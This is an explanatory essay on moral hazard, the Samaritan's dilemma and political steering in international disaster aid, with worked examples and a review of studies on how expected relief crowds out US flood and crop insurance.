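# Moral hazard and political manipulation in international emergency assistance

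## What can go wrong when states promise each other help in an emergency?

Emergency assistance is money, goods, people, equipment or expertise that one state or international body gives another to deal with an emergency, such as an earthquake, an epidemic, a reactor accident or a government's sudden inability to pay its foreign debts. United Nations agencies bring food, shelter and medical care after disasters and during wars. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) lends to governments in financial crisis. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) deals with nuclear and radiological accidents. A state can ask for help from the agency or through it, according to the IAEA's *International assistance*, and the agency keeps a network of states that have listed in advance what help they could give. Governments also help each other directly.

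The UN's humanitarian office asked donors for $33 billion for 2026, and for 2027 it is asking for $37 billion to help 148 million people in 41 countries, according to Reuters' *UN raises 2027 aid appeal to $37 billion* (2026). The European Union runs a separate scheme for sending rescue teams, firefighting planes and supplies, which any country can call on. The European Commission says the scheme has been activated more than 830 times since 2001, including 64 times in 2025.

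Emergency help between states saves lives. Most of its problems arise because it also changes what people do when they expect to receive it or have it to give.

Most states have committed to less than the word "promise" suggests. The *Draft articles on the protection of persons in the event of disasters* (2016), written by the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, are a good guide to the rules. Under these articles, a state must seek outside help when a disaster manifestly exceeds its own capacity. Other states "may" offer help. They must consider a request quickly and answer it, but they need not agree, and they can stop helping at any time after giving notice. The articles do not yet bind anyone. Governments will meet in Manila from 25 January to 12 February 2027 to negotiate a treaty based on the draft, and the United Nations General Assembly wants it concluded by the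 end of that year. For now, a government that skimps on flood defences because it expects others to rescue it is usually relying on habit and sympathy, not a legal commitment.

### From the event to the accounts

Most requests for help follow roughly the same course:

1. Event. A river bursts its banks, or a reactor leaks.
2. Declaration. The government declares an emergency, which in many countries frees money and gives officials special powers.
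3. Request. The government asks for help. The UN General Assembly laid down in 1991, in resolution 46/182, that humanitarian help should come with the affected country's consent and in principle on its appeal. The state that asks is the requesting state, and the state or body that helps is the assisting party.
4. Assessment. Officials and aid workers estimate how many people need help and of what kind. The UN's Emergency Relief Coordinator, a post that the same resolution created, organises assessment missions and prepares joint appeals for money, as OCHA, the UN's humanitarian office, describes.
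5. Offer. Other states say what they can send, and the requesting state accepts what fits its needs.
6. Delivery. Planes land, teams deploy and money changes hands.
7. Accounting. Donors and recipients check where the help went.

In practice, the order of assessment and appeal varies. A government may assess the damage before it decides whether to ask for help, as governments and Red Cross societies recommended in guidelines they adopted in 2007, which are reproduced in the International Federation of Red Cross and Red Crescent Societies' *Introduction to the Guidelines* (2011). An appeal may also go out before anyone has properly assessed the damage. Under the 2010 guidance *Consolidated Appeals Process (CAP)*, aid agencies were to issue a first "flash appeal" within a week of the event, based on "available information and reasonable inference", and revise their projects afterwards. This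 is sensible when people need water immediately, but it means that the first figures donors see are partly guesses.

The list leaves out the years before the event, when a government builds flood defences or doesn't.

### What moral hazard is

Moral hazard means taking less care because someone else will bear part of the loss. The term comes from the nineteenth-century fire insurance trade, and insurance still gives the clearest account of how it works. Parra and Winter (2023), in *Optimal Insurance Contracts under Moral Hazard*, set out the standard model. A householder has wealth *w*, pays a premium *r*, suffers a random loss *x* and receives a payout *I(x)* that depends on the loss. She ends up with

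*w − r − x + I(x)*.

Taking care requires effort, but it makes heavy losses less likely. If the policy repays every loss in full, so that *I(x) = x*, the repayment cancels the loss and the homeowner ends up with *w − r* whatever happens to the house. Care then takes effort without benefiting her financially, so she takes none if money is all that matters to her. Insurers respond by leaving part of the loss with the customer, often through a deductible, the first part of any loss, which she pays herself.

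Moral hazard can arise after an emergency as well as before it. Parra and Winter illustrate the later kind with medical care, where a patient spends more on treatment when the insurer pays most of the bill. The government of a flooded country might likewise report the flood honestly but ask for ten helicopters when it would have hired only four with its own money.

Whether moral hazard applies to states, which pay no premium and sign no policy, depends on how the term is defined. Parra and Winter reserve it for parties who have a contract, though they admit that the boundary is tenuous. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight defined it more broadly, as any situation in which one person decides and somebody else bears the results. McCaffrey (2016) revives this view in *The Morals of Moral Hazard*. Foreign aid after a flood fits Knight's definition well enough.

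Moral hazard is different from fraud, although early insurers used the term both for the man who burned down his shop to collect on the policy and for the one who merely stopped checking the stove. In 1968 the economist Mark Pauly objected that people who use more medical care once they have insurance are simply responding to a lower price. Kenneth Arrow, whose 1963 paper had started the modern discussion, replied that conduct can be both rational and wrong. Both points are valid as far as they go, but moral hazard, unlike fraud, doesn't require a lie or a theft. A finance minister who spends money on schools instead of levees, because foreign donors will help if the river floods, has deceived nobody and may even be serving her voters well.

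*Moral Dimensions of Moral Hazards* (Braynen, 2013) describes people who expose themselves to more risk when someone else bears the costs "should they get unlucky". A disaster alone is weak evidence of how much care a government took, because careful countries can be unlucky and careless ones can go decades without a flood. The sign of moral hazard is a change in how much care a government takes after a change in who pays for the damage.

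Baker (1996), in *On the Genealogy of Moral Hazard*, criticises American commentators for concluding from moral hazard that "less is more", meaning that less welfare would lead to less poverty. He argues that economists usually overestimate how much insurance changes behaviour in practice and underestimate the good it does. His objection also applies to disaster relief. Even proof that aid makes governments a little careless would not show that cutting it would save more people, through better levees, than it would kill through a lack of tents and medicine.

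### Three worries, and one flood

Moral hazard is one of several problems that can arise. It occurs when states that expect help do less to prevent emergencies in the years before one happens. Claimants may also exaggerate or fake a need when they declare an emergency, request help or have their needs assessed. Finally, donors and recipient governments may steer help for political ends. Donors do this mostly when they decide what to offer, and recipients during delivery, though a government can also declare an emergency, or refuse to, with an election in mind.

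Existing rules already address all of these problems. The International Law Commission would require every state to reduce the risk of disasters. The IFRC guidelines call for prompt assessments, specific requests, and aid priorities based on need alone, and they call for recipients to use donations as the donors intended. These rules suggest that the temptations exist, but they do not show how common the failures are.

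Moral hazard can occur without political manipulation. In a hypothetical country with one big river, engineers put the chance of a severe flood over the next few decades at one in two, and the damage at $100 million. A levee that would stop the flood costs $45 million and saves $50 million on average, so it is worth building. But the government expects foreigners to cover $20 million of any damage, which reduces the country's own average saving to half of $80 million, or $40 million. Because that is less than the levee costs, the government doesn't build it, and the river floods. Officials then correctly count 200,000 homeless people, and donors and ministries share out the aid strictly by need.

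Suppose instead that the government built the levee, and a flood higher than any on record went over the top. Again 200,000 people lose their homes, but the ministry reports 300,000. Tents arrive for 300,000 and go to every district in fair proportion, so the only fault is the false count.

Politics can decide who gets help even when a government has maintained its levee and accurately reported the losses from a record flood. A donor that wants to lease a naval base there may send twice what it sent to a neighbour with the same losses. Within the country, the president's office may send the first tents to the districts that voted for him. If there is no such favouritism either, the disaster is just bad luck.

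The same questions now arise for artificial intelligence. A dangerous AI incident could cross borders, and the state where it starts may lack the skills to contain it. An offer of help might encourage that state to raise the alarm early. States have begun to discuss alerts about such incidents, and adding a promise of help would raise all three worries.

### What would count as evidence

Weaker prevention should show up in levee budgets, building codes and insurance policies. The best evidence would come from two places equally exposed to floods, where the one that expected more aid protected itself less. Comparable figures on prevention are scarce across countries, so researchers often infer prevention from death tolls. *Aid, natural disasters and the samaritan's dilemma*, a World Bank working paper by Raschky and Schwindt, related countries' dependence on foreign aid to the death tolls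 of major storms, floods and earthquakes between 1980 and 2002. (The Samaritan's dilemma is the position of a helper who cannot credibly refuse to help after the event.) In their model, aid can strengthen a country's protective efforts as well as weaken them. They found that the weakening effect was larger for storms, while the evidence for floods and earthquakes was mixed. Death tolls are a rough measure of prevention, though, because they also depend on the wind speed, the hour of the day and the state of the hospitals.

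The amount of help matters too. *Foreign Aid in the Aftermath of Large Natural Disasters*, a study of disasters between 1970 and 2008, found that the extra aid typically covered only 3% of the estimated economic damage. If aid covered 3% of the damage in the invented flood instead of 20%, the levee would save the country $48.5 million on average, well above its cost, and the government would build it. At that level, aid would change only decisions that were already close. But ministers may care less about the whole economy's loss than about their own budget and the anger of voters, and foreign relief could offset a much larger share of those.

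The way to test for overstated need is to compare the claim with an independent count, such as one from satellite images or a later household survey. A gap alone proves little, because an honest estimate made in haste will also be wrong. But honest errors should fall on both sides of the true figure. If most of the claims are too high, and by more where more money depends on the figure, exaggeration becomes the more likely explanation.

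Detecting political steering requires comparing equally needy places that received unequal help. Published findings conflict. *Foreign Aid in the Aftermath of Large Natural Disasters* found no evidence that donors' politics set the size of the increase in aid. Raschky and Schwindt, in *On the Channel and Type of International Disaster Aid*, found that oil and trade relationships mattered alongside need, and that donors used cash and direct government-to-government transfers to signal such interests. Both could be right, because different donors may favour different countries, and their favouritism would then partly cancel out in a country's total.

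It is hard to measure whether aid weakens precautions, because the conditions that increase losses also attract aid. A violent storm kills more people than a mild one and brings in more money, so a simple comparison would make aid appear to increase deaths even if it had no effect on precautions. Poverty creates the same problem over a longer period, since poor countries tend to have weaker buildings and to receive more aid. Effective relief, however, lowers the death toll after the event, which can hide a lapse in prevention.

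Studying aid that arrived before a disaster helps somewhat, because this year's storm cannot have caused last year's aid. Raschky and Schwindt used this approach in *Aid, catastrophes and the Samaritan's dilemma* to study 5,089 disasters in 81 developing countries between 1979 and 2012, and concluded that past aid weakens the incentive to protect against disasters. Yet a country that floods every few years will have received aid after earlier floods and will probably flood again. To separate the effect of aid from the effect of flood risk, a researcher needs variation in aid that is unrelated to that risk.

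Tests for political favouritism run into the same difficulty. A donor's ally may get more aid because the disaster hit it harder, so researchers have to control for severity. If they measure severity by the government's own count of victims, an ally that exaggerates will appear to need more help. Wind speeds and earthquake magnitudes are safer measures because governments can't inflate them, but they don't fully capture the harm done, since the same wind damages tin roofs far more than concrete ones.

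Whether an event is recorded as a disaster depends partly on whether the government asked for help. *General Definitions and Concepts*, published by the widely used international database EM-DAT, defines a disaster as an event that overwhelms local capacity and makes a request for outside help necessary. Under EM-DAT's *Entry Criteria*, an event qualifies if it killed at least ten people, affected at least a hundred, or led to an emergency declaration or a call for international assistance. A small flood can therefore enter the database because a government appealed for aid, while a flood of the same size in a neighbouring country is left out because its government neither declared an emergency nor made an appeal. A country that has learned to expect help and asks for it readily will then seem to have more disasters than its neighbour, even if both face the same floods and maintain their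 levees equally well.

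## Why might a promise of rescue weaken prevention?

Donors could announce that they will not help any government that neglects its flood defences, but a government can ignore this threat if it expects them to help anyway. Once a flood has happened, refusing aid would hurt people who did not cut the levee budget, and it would not restore the levee. A donor that cares about those people will send aid.

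The economist James Buchanan named the problem in a 1975 essay, *The Samaritan's Dilemma*, after the biblical traveller who stops to help a wounded stranger. He was writing about Western societies in general, not about foreign aid, and feared that they had become too soft-hearted to stop people from exploiting them.

### Buchanan's game

A helper, the Samaritan, decides whether to give, and a recipient decides whether to work or to work less. Buchanan ranked the four outcomes for each player from 4 (best) to 1 (worst). Sescon's *The conditional altruist and the Samaritan's dilemma* reproduces the table for what Buchanan called the active dilemma, with the Samaritan's ranking first in each pair.

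| | Recipient works | Recipient works less |
|---|---|---|
| Samaritan helps | 4, 3 | 3, 4 |
| Samaritan refuses | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |

The Samaritan is better off helping whether the recipient works (4 rather than 2) or works less (3 rather than 1). The recipient can see this, so he expects help and compares only the payoffs in the top row, where he gets 4 by working less and 3 by working. He therefore works less and the Samaritan helps him anyway, although she would have preferred to help someone who was also helping himself. He is able to work, and he would if she refused to help, because he would then get 2 by working and only 1 by working less.

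In the passive dilemma, the Samaritan wants to give only if the recipient is not working. Sescon shows that this game has two stable outcomes: the recipient works and gets nothing, or he works less and gets help. The result then depends heavily on who moves first. Disaster relief looks more like this version, since donors don't want to send aid to a country whose levees held. The recipient also has the advantage of moving first, because a government sets its levee budget years before the flood and donors decide what to send afterwards.

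Dijkstra (2002), in *Samaritan vs Rotten Kid*, models the passive dilemma with amounts of money and effort instead of rankings. A recipient who has earned little benefits more from an extra dollar, so a Samaritan who decides last gives him more. He can foresee this, and he works less than she would like because working less raises the gift. If she fixes the gift first and cannot change it, working less no longer raises it, and he works as much as she would have chosen for him.

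### Why the threat fails

In the active dilemma, the Samaritan could announce that she will help only if the recipient works. If he believed her, he would expect a payoff of 3 from working and 1 from working less, so he would work. But if he doesn't work despite the threat, she gets 1 by carrying it out and 3 by helping him, so she helps.

This is time inconsistency, in which the best policy to announce beforehand is no longer the best one to carry out later. Schmidtchen argues in *To Help or not to Help* that Buchanan's dilemma is basically a problem of this kind. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott used a flood plain as an example in their classic 1977 paper on time inconsistency. A government that wants nobody to live on the plain can declare that it will never build dams there. People build houses there anyway, because they know the government will protect them once the houses are up. Raschky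 and Schwindt apply the same reasoning to governments that expect foreign aid.

Buchanan's remedy was what he called strategic courage. As a column in the economics magazine ProMarket explains, the Samaritan has to accept the pain of seeing the recipient go without now, so that the recipient will look after himself later. Buchanan doubted that modern people had this courage. *Altruism and Strategic Courage* explicitly adds altruism to his model and finds that more altruistic Samaritans are less likely to hold firm, which supports his doubt. It is hard to regret that donors lack strategic courage after an earthquake, when it would mean leaving injured people without surgeons so that some other government enforces its building code ten years later.

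A helper who doubts her own ability to refuse aid can delegate the decision to someone else. Schmidtchen compares delegation with punishing the recipient in a repeated game and changing the structure of a single game. In his analysis, only delegation works. But the agent must be willing to refuse aid, so an organisation that exists to give it seems poorly suited to the role. *The Samaritan bureaucracy in international transfers* extends Buchanan's model to international aid organisations to explain how their standing commitments to transfer resources can have perverse effects.

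### Insurance instead of cash

Helpers who can't refuse may still be able to choose what kind of help they give, and when. Coate (1995), in *Altruism, the Samaritan's Dilemma, and Government Transfer Policy*, considers rich people who care about poor people, and poor people who dislike risk and may suffer a loss. A government makes transfers on behalf of the rich. If it gives cash with no conditions, the poor may spend it on things other than insurance and rely on charity if the loss occurs, in which case the rich pay twice. Coate's solution is for the government to give the poor insurance instead of cash.

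The same reasoning applies to insurance. Suppose a country has a 10% chance of losing $100 million. A policy that repays the whole loss has to cost at least $10 million, because that is the average payout. A cautious government with no hope of aid might well buy it. But if foreign donors would cover $50 million of an uninsured loss and nothing of an insured one, the policy adds only $50 million to what the government would receive anyway. A 10% chance of that extra money is worth $5 million on average, so few finance ministers would pay $10 million for the policy. If donors buy the policy for the country before the disaster, the country has full cover and the donors face no appeal afterwards.

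A free policy solves the insurance problem but can weaken prevention. If someone else pays the premium and the insurer repays every loss, the government has no financial reason to spend on prevention. Donors can avoid this by contributing a fixed sum towards a premium that depends on the risk. Suppose the government can cut the chance of the loss to 2% by spending 6 on prevention, which lowers the fair premium from 10 to 2. With a fixed contribution of 10, it can pay for both the prevention and the policy and keep the remaining 2. This works only if the insurer can verify that the prevention work has been done.

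Coate's argument works better as advice to governments than as an explanation of what they do. In *Transfers in Cash and In-Kind*, Currie and Gahvari reviewed the reasons governments give people goods and services instead of money. They concluded that paternalism and taxpayers' concern for what the poor consume explain most such programmes better than the Samaritan's dilemma does.

### A government that divides its budget

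In Buchanan's game the recipient chooses how hard to work. Cohen and Werker (2004), in *Towards an Understanding of the Root Causes of Forced Migration*, instead model the recipient as a government that divides a fixed sum between disaster prevention and everything else. The government cares about its people's welfare, its own political strength and the money it has for other purposes. A shock such as a drought strikes with a fixed probability. Prevention doesn't change that probability, but it reduces the harm, and each extra dollar reduces it by less than the one before.

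After a disaster, aid agencies send relief until another dollar would do more good elsewhere in the world. This leaves the victims as well off as if their government had spent a certain amount, *d\**, on prevention. A government that spends more than *d\** gets no relief. If it spends less, which Cohen and Werker call neglect, the agencies make up the difference, however large, so an extra dollar of prevention does not improve the victims' final welfare. The government's only remaining reason to spend on prevention is political, since relief does not restore the strength that a friendly region loses in a disaster.

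Aid in this model therefore gives a government an incentive to cut protection to almost nothing, while a government that stays above *d\** spends what it would have spent without aid. Neglect becomes more attractive as agencies become more willing to step in. Cohen and Werker call this the bailout effect, and it is stronger if officials can steal some of the relief.

The result depends on relief being a substitute for prevention. Raschky and Schwindt, who model a donor that cares about the recipient's welfare, think it mostly is, because tents and food are useful even where nobody prepared. But a government that keeps an airstrip in good repair makes foreign relief more useful, and a donor might send more as a result. Sescon makes a similar point about a farming family. Extra food may lead the family to work less, but a tractor and some training may lead it to work more if it has enough land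 to use them.

Cohen and Werker also assume that a dollar of relief achieves less than a dollar of prevention. Economists at a Harvard seminar pointed out to them that relief has a big advantage because it comes after everyone knows where the disaster happened. Money for prevention has to cover many valleys that will never flood. If that advantage is large enough, a government that spends little on prevention and waits for help may not be wasting anything.

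The model predicts that pariah states, which can't count on foreign help, will protect themselves better. Cohen and Werker offer Libya under Muammar Qadhafi as an example. The international disaster database they used listed one natural disaster there after 1969, compared with 43 in neighbouring Algeria. They also note that South Africa lost 808 people to natural disasters between 1962 and early 1990, when apartheid had isolated it, and 920 in the much shorter period from then to the end of 2002, while deaths in Africa as a whole fell sharply. This evidence is thin, partly because Algeria had six times as many people as Libya. Pariah governments also have reasons to hide their losses, which is why Cohen and Werker did not attempt a statistical test. They acknowledge that Sudan and North Korea were pariahs that had terrible disasters.

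### A worked example

To keep the arithmetic simple, prevention in this example makes the disaster less likely, which it does not do in Cohen and Werker's model. A state faces a 10% chance of losing 100. If it spends 6 on prevention, the chance falls to 2%. Its average loss drops from 10 to 2, so spending 6 saves 8, and the state invests if it expects no aid.

Now suppose that foreign aid will cover half of any loss. The state's own average loss is 5 without prevention and 1 with it. Spending 6 would save it only 4, so it doesn't invest. More generally, if aid covers a share *a* of the loss, the state invests only when

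*8 × (1 − a) > 6*,

which means that prevention stops paying once aid covers more than 25% of the loss. The average costs look like this:

| | State pays | Donor pays | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No aid, no prevention | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| No aid, prevention | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Aid covers half, no prevention | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Aid covers half, prevention | 7 | 1 | 8 |

The state is better off neglecting prevention and receiving aid, which costs it 5, than receiving no aid, which costs it 8. The donor pays another 5 for the neglect, so together they spend 10 on a problem they could have handled for 8.

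Money can't replace much of what people lose in a disaster, above all their lives. Suppose it can replace only 20 of the 100, and aid covers half of that. The state still bears 90 of any loss, so prevention saves it 7.2 and it invests. Even if donors covered the whole 20, prevention would save the state 6.4 and it would still invest. A government that puts a high value on its citizens' lives has good reason to protect them however generous donors are. This may be the best argument against worrying too much about moral hazard in disaster relief, though it is weaker for a government that doesn't care whether its citizens die.

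In the earlier case where aid covers half of everything, investing in prevention would leave the state 2 worse off but save the donor 4. If the donor pays 2.1 towards prevention, the state pays the remaining 3.9 plus an average loss of 1, or 4.9 instead of 5. The donor pays 2.1 plus 1, or 3.1 instead of 5. Any contribution between 2 and 4 leaves both better off. Cohen and Werker similarly argue that donors who offer free relief should also offer free prevention. *Transmuting Samaritan's Dilemmas in Irrigation Aid* (2010) concludes that joint investment in canals by donors and farmers can turn the dilemma into a game that both sides win.

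However, the donor has to be sure that the state would not have invested anyway. In the version where money can make good only 20 of the 100 lost, the state would have spent the 6 on prevention without help, so a contribution of 2.1 would free 2.1 of its money for something else. States may also learn to delay investing until someone offers to share the cost.

The underlying problem is that the donor shares the loss but not the cost of avoiding it. Dijkstra compares Buchanan's dilemma with the economist Gary Becker's "rotten kid theorem", in which a selfish child behaves well because a loving parent decides last. The parent shares out the family's income and always gives the child something, so the child gains from anything that increases it. A disaster donor gives only after a disaster, so a state that spends 6 on prevention and avoids a flood gets nothing from the donor.

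Cohen and Werker suggest changing that by rewarding governments that avoid disasters, or by withdrawing some of their ordinary aid after a deadly one. In the example, a reward would have to exceed 25 to change the state's decision, because prevention raises the chance of earning it by only eight percentage points. The donor would pay this reward 98% of the time to save an average of 4 in relief. Withdrawing 25 of ordinary aid would cost the donor much less, but taking 25 from a stricken state while sending it 50 in relief amounts to sending only 25. A donor willing to do that would not have faced the dilemma to begin with.

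### When the damage crosses a border

States can also underinvest in prevention when nobody offers them aid. Suppose that 40 of the 100 loss falls on countries downstream. Prevention still saves 8 overall, but only 4.8 of that goes to the state at the source, so it doesn't spend the 6 that prevention costs. As before, the state loses money on prevention once more than 25 of the loss falls on others.

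Refusing aid does not solve this problem. Dijkstra shows that a Samaritan who commits herself in advance is sure to get the result she wants only if the recipient's choices affect nobody else. If his choices harm other people, the recipient ignores that harm whether or not he receives a gift. The neighbours in the example could instead pay the state slightly over 1.2 towards prevention and save 3.2 themselves.

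When a disaster's harm can cross borders, neighbouring countries' threats to withhold help are also less believable, because those countries would suffer if they carried them out. Cohen and Werker mention that Congolese people fled into Rwanda when a volcano erupted near Goma, in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, in 2002. Rwanda would have had an interest in any help that let people stay safely at home, whatever it thought of the Congolese government's preparations.

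Such help need not weaken incentives much, though. If foreign engineers stop a flood from spreading downstream, they spare the neighbours a loss that the state at the source was not counting. That state's own loss of 60 stays the same, and so does its reason to prevent the flood. Aid that repairs the state's own damage weakens that incentive, because it reduces the loss the state counts.

### What the argument needs

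For a promise of rescue to weaken prevention in this way, four conditions have to hold.

Rescue can weaken prevention only if the government expects it when deciding how much to spend on prevention. If the government thinks there is only a 40% chance that donors will cover half the loss, the expected cover is 20% and it still invests. This is one reason some rescuers deliberately leave it unclear whether they will help. Unexpected aid cannot have weakened precautions the government took before learning of it, but it may raise expectations of help next time.

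The help must also be large enough, relative to the loss, to change the decision, and how large that is depends on the project. Extra aid typically covers 3% of the damage after a large disaster. That would not change the decision in the example, but it would stop a project that cost 7.9 and saved 8.

A promise of rescue weakens prevention only if donors give help regardless of how careful the government was. If they covered half the loss only for states that had spent the 6 on prevention, the state would invest, because it would face a cost of 7 with prevention and 10 without it. But the state would have to believe that donors would refuse to help after a disaster if it had not invested, which brings back the problem of time inconsistency.

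Finally, a promise of rescue weakens prevention only if the aid rescues the people who decide how much care to take. Ministers set the levee budget, but emergency aid such as tents goes to villagers. If the ministers never cared about the villagers' losses, aid didn't cause that indifference, and cutting it won't make them build levees. Ministers who fear for their jobs may take precautions even when they expect foreigners to feed everyone. Cohen and Werker quote the relief expert Frederick Cuny, who observed that in the Sahel drought "every government fell", in many cases because people were angry about the relief effort. Foreign help reduces that fear only if it is fast and effective enough to save the ministers' jobs.

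## Does expected relief reduce prevention and insurance in practice?

Researchers have studied this question mostly through insurance, because there are yearly records of how much people buy but few of how well they protect their homes. When people buy less insurance because they expect disaster relief, economists call it charity hazard. It is a form of crowding out, in which aid that a party receives or expects leads it to reduce its own prevention or insurance. Buying insurance is a similar choice to taking precautions, since both cost money now and help only if disaster strikes, but insurance doesn't prevent damage, so buying less of it is not the same as taking less care. The best evidence comes from the United States, where the federal government runs a flood insurance programme and also provides relief after floods.

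### Flood insurance in the United States

After a major disaster, the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) can give households grants for uninsured losses, and the Small Business Administration lends to homeowners at low interest. *Does federal disaster assistance crowd out flood insurance?* (Kousky, Michel-Kerjan and Raschky, 2018) compares both kinds of aid with households' purchases of flood insurance between 2000 and 2011.

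Simply comparing aid and insurance purchases across places can't show whether aid discourages people from buying insurance. After the same flood, a town where few people have insurance gets more FEMA grants, which would make aid seem to discourage insurance even if nobody had changed their behaviour. A bad flood also brings in aid and frightens people into buying insurance, which could hide a real effect.

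The usual solution is an instrument, something that affects insurance only by changing how much aid a place receives. Kousky and her co-authors used seats on the congressional subcommittees that oversee FEMA, according to *Flood Insurance Market Penetration and Expectations of Disaster Assistance* (Landry, Turner and Petrolia, 2021). A district with a seat tends to get more aid, and the seat shouldn't otherwise affect how much insurance people there want.

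In the year after households received grants, average insurance cover fell by $4,000 to $5,000, or about 3%. The number of policies did not change, and loans had no consistent effect. This difference makes sense because someone who borrows to repair a house still eventually pays for most of the damage.

Oddly, the fall in cover was larger than the average flood grant of $2,984. The effect is still mild, because cover is only the most an insurer will pay, and the last few thousand dollars of it are cheap. At Florida's average premium of about $2.50 per $1,000 of cover, cutting $4,500 saves a household around $11 a year. A homeowner who goes from $150,000 of cover to $145,500 will usually notice the difference only if a flood almost destroys the house.

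*Does Federal Disaster Assistance Crowd Out Private Demand for Insurance?* (Kousky, Michel-Kerjan and Raschky, 2013), an earlier study by the same researchers, found a much larger effect in Florida. It used a different instrument, which combined the timing of elections with how each county had voted. It estimated that each extra $1,000 in the average grant reduced average cover by about $5,300 to $6,350. At the average grant of $3,667, that comes to around $20,000, more than a tenth of the average policy. The national estimate is the better guide, because the Florida estimate was significant only at the 10% level, a loose standard, and was no longer significant when the researchers left out 2001 or 2005. It also relied partly on just three Senate elections.

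Most federal disaster relief goes not to households but to state and local governments, which use it to clear debris and rebuild roads and public buildings. Davlasheridze and Miao (2019) found in *Does Governmental Assistance Affect Private Decisions to Insure?* that this aid also reduces the share of people with flood insurance. Landry and colleagues report that a 10% increase in these grants lowers that share by about 1.5%.

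This is surprising, since a new road doesn't pay for repairs to a damaged home. Davlasheridze and Miao (2016) offer two explanations in *Does Federal Disaster Assistance Affect Private Protection Behavior*, a set of slides on an early version of the work. People may take the rebuilding as a sign that the government will bail them out too, or they may think the rebuilt town is safer. Only the first would be charity hazard. Someone who drops a policy because the town has better drains may be making a sensible decision.

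All these studies measure aid that places have already received, but charity hazard depends on what people expect. Landry and colleagues used a 2010 survey that asked property owners near the Gulf of Mexico to rate, from 1 to 5, how likely they were to qualify for various kinds of aid, including federal grants for home repairs. Those who gave the repair grants a 3 or higher were 25 to 42 percentage points less likely to have flood insurance, depending on the model. This is a very large effect in a sample where only a third of people had a policy. It is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of about 9 to 57 points for the preferred estimate.

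The instruments may also exaggerate the effect. One was the amount of FEMA grants each respondent's county had recently received. Because those grants pay for uninsured losses, counties where few people buy insurance receive more of them, whatever their residents expect. Landry and colleagues estimate that charity hazard could account for 817,000 uninsured homes across the country, a large extrapolation from 548 households on one coast.

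### Farmers with two kinds of protection

The US government heavily subsidises crop insurance for farmers, and Congress often votes them extra money after a bad harvest. It made such payments every year from 1990 to 2010, at an average of $1.8 billion a year. *Does the Samaritan's Dilemma Matter?* (Deryugina and Kirwan, 2016) examines how this aid affected farmers' insurance.

The study's instrument for disaster payments was the share of a county's voters who backed a third-party candidate in the last presidential election. These voters have weak ties to the main parties, so politicians have more reason to court them, and helping farmers is popular even among people who don't farm. When the third-party share rose by one standard deviation, disaster payments to the county rose by about a third.

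For each 1% increase in expected aid, farmers spent 0.2% less on insurance. They insured just as many acres but chose less generous plans. The number of the most generous policies, which start paying when a farmer's harvest or revenue falls below 80 to 90% of its expected value, fell by about 1.2%, while the number of policies in the least generous groups rose by 0.2%.

The rules for disaster payments encourage farmers to buy less insurance. A farmer can usually collect these payments on top of insurance until the two, plus the value of the surviving crop, reach 95% of what the whole crop would have been worth, so buying less insurance leaves room for larger disaster payments. Farmers still have reason to buy some insurance, because Congress might not approve disaster payments and the most basic plans cost farmers almost nothing.

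Deryugina and Kirwan also found that when expected aid rose by 10%, farmers spent about 1.2% less on fertiliser and 0.6% less on labour, and the value of their harvest per acre fell by 0.3%. Cutting this spending resembles a lack of care more than buying less insurance does, though switching to a crop that needed less fertiliser would produce similar results.

US crop insurance is only a partial test of Coate's proposal that governments should give people full insurance instead of cash relief, because Congress never managed to stop the relief. The government now pays about two-thirds of the premiums, and disaster payments still crowd out insurance. In 1994 Congress expanded crop insurance and made emergency spending on farm disasters harder to approve. Representative Larry Combest announced "an end to emergency spending for agricultural disasters". Four years later, Congress went back to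 treating such payments as emergency spending, so the farmers who had ignored the announcement were right.

### Why some studies find more insurance after aid

*The Demand for Flood Insurance* (Browne and Hoyt, 2000), the usual reference for the term "charity hazard", found no sign of it. In state-level data from 1983 to 1993, more disaster aid went with more flood insurance. People also bought more insurance after a year of heavy flood losses, which probably explains the result, since a flood brings aid to a state and also reminds its residents that they could be flooded. Kousky and colleagues add that the aid figures covered every type of disaster and included money for businesses and local governments.

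When three later studies leave out the instruments, two of them also find that more aid goes with more insurance, and the third finds only a small fall:

| | Without instruments | With instruments |
|---|---|---|
| Average flood cover in Florida, per extra $1,000 in the average grant (Kousky and colleagues) | down $279 | down $5,300 to $6,350 |
| Farmers' spending on crop insurance, per 10% more disaster aid (Deryugina and Kirwan) | up about 0.1% | down 2% |
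| Chance that a Gulf Coast household has flood insurance, if it expects aid (Landry and colleagues) | up 8 points | down 33 points |

The case for charity hazard depends heavily on the instruments. Most of them come from American politics, so they could be invalid for related reasons. If a factory closes, for example, angry voters may turn to a third party while farmers who had second jobs there struggle to pay their premiums. Deryugina and Kirwan's evidence is the most convincing of the three. They guard against this problem by controlling for local incomes and employment. They also got similar results when they left out counties where farming ever provided more than 5% of jobs, so in most places farmers could hardly have driven the vote.

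A more recent study also found that insurance coverage increased after aid. *Role of Post-Disaster Federal Payouts on Flood Insurance in the US* (2023) covered 1,158 counties that suffered flood damage in declared disasters between 2016 and 2020. It matched counties that received federal payouts with similar counties that did not. In the following year, payouts raised the number of flood policies by 5.2% and the total value insured by 4.6%.

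A legal requirement might explain the rise. Owners of damaged homes in high-risk areas who accept a FEMA grant or a federal disaster loan must buy flood insurance or keep the policy they have. Aid could therefore increase the number of policies even if it made everyone less willing to buy one voluntarily.

Kousky and colleagues checked this in their Florida study by removing policies that people had bought because of the rule. Grants slightly increased the share of households with insurance, but the increase was no longer statistically significant once those policies were removed. The researchers concluded that the rule was working as intended. But the estimated increase was almost the same size in both cases, so the loss of significance is weak evidence that the rule caused the increase.

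Florida also had too many policies for the rule to make much difference. In 2005, a bad hurricane year, the state received about 4,100 flood grants and 24,200 disaster loans, while about 1.1 million policies covered single-family homes in a typical year. Even if every aid recipient had bought a policy for the first time, the total would have risen by only 2.5%. The rule could matter much more where few people have flood insurance. The average American county had about 1,600 policies between 1992 and 2010, so a 5.2% increase is only 83 households, which the rule could easily account for after a serious flood.

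Fear could also explain these results. Matching makes counties similar only in the ways researchers measure, so the counties that received payouts may still have had worse floods. The number of policies also rose faster than the total value insured, so the average policy shrank by about 0.6%. People may have cut their cover, as Kousky and colleagues found, or the new customers may have bought small policies.

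A better way to test the effect of the rule is to look at people it doesn't apply to. Landry and colleagues left out households that might have received aid in the past and found that people who expected aid were less likely to have insurance. Davlasheridze and Miao studied grants to local governments, which don't require residents to buy insurance, and found that fewer people had insurance afterwards. These results suggest that the rule masks a real fall in demand for insurance.

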